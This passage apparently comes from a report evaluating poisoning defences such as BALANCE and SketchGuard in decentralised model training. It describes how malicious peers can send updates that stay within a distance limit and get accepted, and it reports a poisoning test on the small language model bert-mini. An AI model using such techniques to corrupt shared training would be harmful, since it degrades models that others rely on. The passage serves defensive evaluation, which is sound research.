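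That trend may not be reliable, for two reasons. The attack was designed mainly to get past SketchGuard's compressed summaries, so an attacker who only had to get past BALANCE could probably choose a more harmful direction at the same distance. Training also lasted only 35 rounds, compared with 2,000 on MNIST in the 2024 study, and small pushes like PoisonedFL's could add up over a longer run.

The result also makes BALANCE's near-perfect scores from 2024 less convincing. Many of the attacks tested that year, like the scaled-up backdoor, sent distant models that BALANCE could easily reject. BALANCE's error also stayed at 0.10 under the stealthier "A little is enough" attack, but that attack raised the error of plain averaging only to 0.13, so it was not a severe test. In the retest, with the looser limit, BALANCE accepted the models from this attack.

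Rangwala and colleagues also tested bert-mini, a small language model with 11.2 million parameters. Ten peers trained it for 12 rounds to sort news stories by topic. With 40 per cent of the peers malicious, the error was 0.23 under an attack that hides large changes from the compressed summaries. BALANCE's full distance check is well suited to catching such changes. The researchers did not try the attack from inside the limit on this model. The model is about 6,400 times smaller than the one in the Covenant run.
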